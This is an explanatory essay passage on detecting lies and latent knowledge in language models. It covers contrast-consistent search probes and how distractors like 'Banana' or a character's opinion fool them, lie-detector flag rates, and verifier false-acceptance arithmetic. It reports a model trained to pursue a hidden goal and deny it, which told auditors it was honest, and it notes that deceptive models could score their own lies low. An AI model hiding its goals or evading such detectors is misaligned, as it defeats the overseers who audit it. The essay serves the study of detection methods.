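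Contrast-consistent search resembles asking for a verdict, because the model has to process a finished claim. Like a verdict, it may pick up information that the model doesn't use when it answers an open question, but it doesn't rely on the model to report that information. Someone still has to supply the claim, and, as with other probes, the result may not reflect the information available to the model while it was answering. Burns and colleagues note that the method works only if the model is actively evaluating whether the input is true. They didn't test it on models that were lying.

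The main objection is that many things besides truth have the pattern that the method looks for. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, give a short proof. Let $h$ be any rule that assigns each question 0 or 1, for example according to whether it has an even number of words. Define a probe by $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$. For each question, the two terms of its loss are then

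$$\bigl(1 - h - (1-h)\bigr)^2 = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \min\{h,\,1-h\}^2 = 0,$$

so the loss is zero, the lowest possible value, although the probe has nothing to do with truth.

The proof shows only that such probes can exist. To test whether training finds them, Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Probes that had been good at telling positive reviews from negative ones now did no better than chance, and many sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. In a more realistic version, the prompt described a character called Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave her a randomly chosen opinion of each review. The probes learned to detect Alice's opinion instead of the review's.

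*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) argues that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, their wording, but that the next most prominent difference need not be knowledge.

The researchers' own opinion is the one that matters most, and they can't easily test whether a probe tracks it, because a probe that did would pass all their tests. This is the same problem as the human simulator, but in a probe instead of a reporter. A defender could say that real questions don't end in "Banana", and that researchers can test for other distractions, like Alice.

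The probe's output isn't a degree of belief either. In *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann point out that if a probe gives 0.6 to a claim and 0.4 to its negation, it can lower its loss by changing these to 0.99 and 0.01. The loss falls from 0.16 to 0.0001, however unsure the model is.

### What a lie detector's flag means

In some recent tests on dishonest models, asking the model has worked better than probing. Wang and colleagues quoted a model's earlier conversation back to it in a new context and asked it to score how likely its reply was to contain a factual error. Across their five kinds of dishonesty, the scores had an average AUROC of 0.82, meaning a false reply got a higher score than a true one about 82% of the time. Fine-tuning the model for honesty before asking worked best, with an AUROC of 0.88. Altering the model's activations to make it more honest reduced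 the figure to 0.54, close to guessing.

Quoting the conversation worked better than asking the model, in the same conversation, whether its last reply was inaccurate. We would expect this if some of the pressure to lie came from the situation.

Researchers had specifically trained three of the five models to lie or hide something. Their verdicts were still of some use because the training taught them to lie in particular contexts but didn't teach them to defend the lies everywhere. Wang and colleagues take the result as some evidence that consistent deception may not easily arise by default, though they say they made little effort to build models that would lie consistently. A model with a lasting reason to deceive might lie much more consistently.

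The closest case to a lasting reason was a model that the researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. It scored much lower than the others, though it is unclear how well it knew its own goal. Asking it repeatedly worked better. When the researchers prompted it to be honest and took four replies to each question, at least one of the four was honest about as often as a single reply from their best honesty-trained version. An auditor could use this method if there were some way to check the model's confessions.

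Most of these detectors flag about 5% of ordinary replies, so deliberate lies would be hard to find among the flagged ones. Suppose ten of 10,000 replies are deliberate lies, and a detector flags eight of them and 5% of the rest. A reviewer would then have about 508 flagged replies to read, and fewer than 2% would be deliberate lies.

Wang and colleagues count recognisable mistakes as lies, so the other 500 needn't be false alarms. But a flag then means roughly the same as the Suez model's "no" to 1859: when the model checks the reply, it judges that something in it is false. That is a good reason to check the facts, but it doesn't show whether the model meant to mislead anyone.

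To find the eight lies, the reviewer would have to remove the incentive and see which falsehoods disappear. The pile would still be missing two lies, and they might be the most serious ones, since a model determined to deceive would also have a reason to give its own lies a low score.

### Someone has to supply the claim

Even an honest verifier can judge only the claims it is shown. When the Suez model rejects 1859, the user learns only that the canal didn't open that year. To get the right date from verdicts alone, someone has to ask about 1869.

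Suppose a user has $N$ candidate answers, exactly one of which is right. The verifier accepts the right answer with probability $s$ and each wrong one with probability $f$, the false-acceptance rate. If its errors are independent, the probability that it accepts the right answer and nothing else is

$$s\,(1-f)^{N-1}.$$

For GPT-5.4 on old basketball scores, $s = 0.8$ and $f = 0.12$. The table also shows what would happen if the model accepted only 1% of wrong answers.

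| Candidates | Only the right one accepted, $f = 12\%$ | Wrong ones accepted on average, $f = 12\%$ | Only the right one accepted, $f = 1\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 0.1 | 79% |
| 5 | 48% | 0.5 | 77% |
| 10 | 25% | 1.1 | 73% |
| 100 | Almost 0% | 11.9 | 30% |

The model's verdicts can settle a disagreement between two friends, but they are a poor way to search for an answer. A user who knows only that the canal opened in the nineteenth century would have to check 100 different years. At the basketball rates, the model would accept about 12 wrong years, and probably 1869 as well. To accept only 1869 more than half the time, it would need a false-acceptance rate below about 0.5%. It is also more likely to accept a wrong year that has some connection with the canal, as 1859 does.

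Ranking the candidate answers by score would at least leave the user with one answer, but the right answer has to be on the list, and the model often can't produce it. Gekhman and colleagues had to add it themselves for most of their questions, which nobody could do for a fact that no person knows.

Asking about a broader claim can avoid the need for a long list. Christiano and colleagues suggest asking whether the camera shows what is really happening in the vault. An honest "no" would be enough to reject a plan, even if it used a kind of tampering that nobody understood or had thought of. But the decision then depends on a single answer, about the subject on which a deceptive model would have the strongest reason to lie. Wang and colleagues asked the model with the hidden goal a similarly broad question, whether it had any hidden objectives, and told it to be completely honest. It assured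 them that it was open and honest, and didn't mention the goal.
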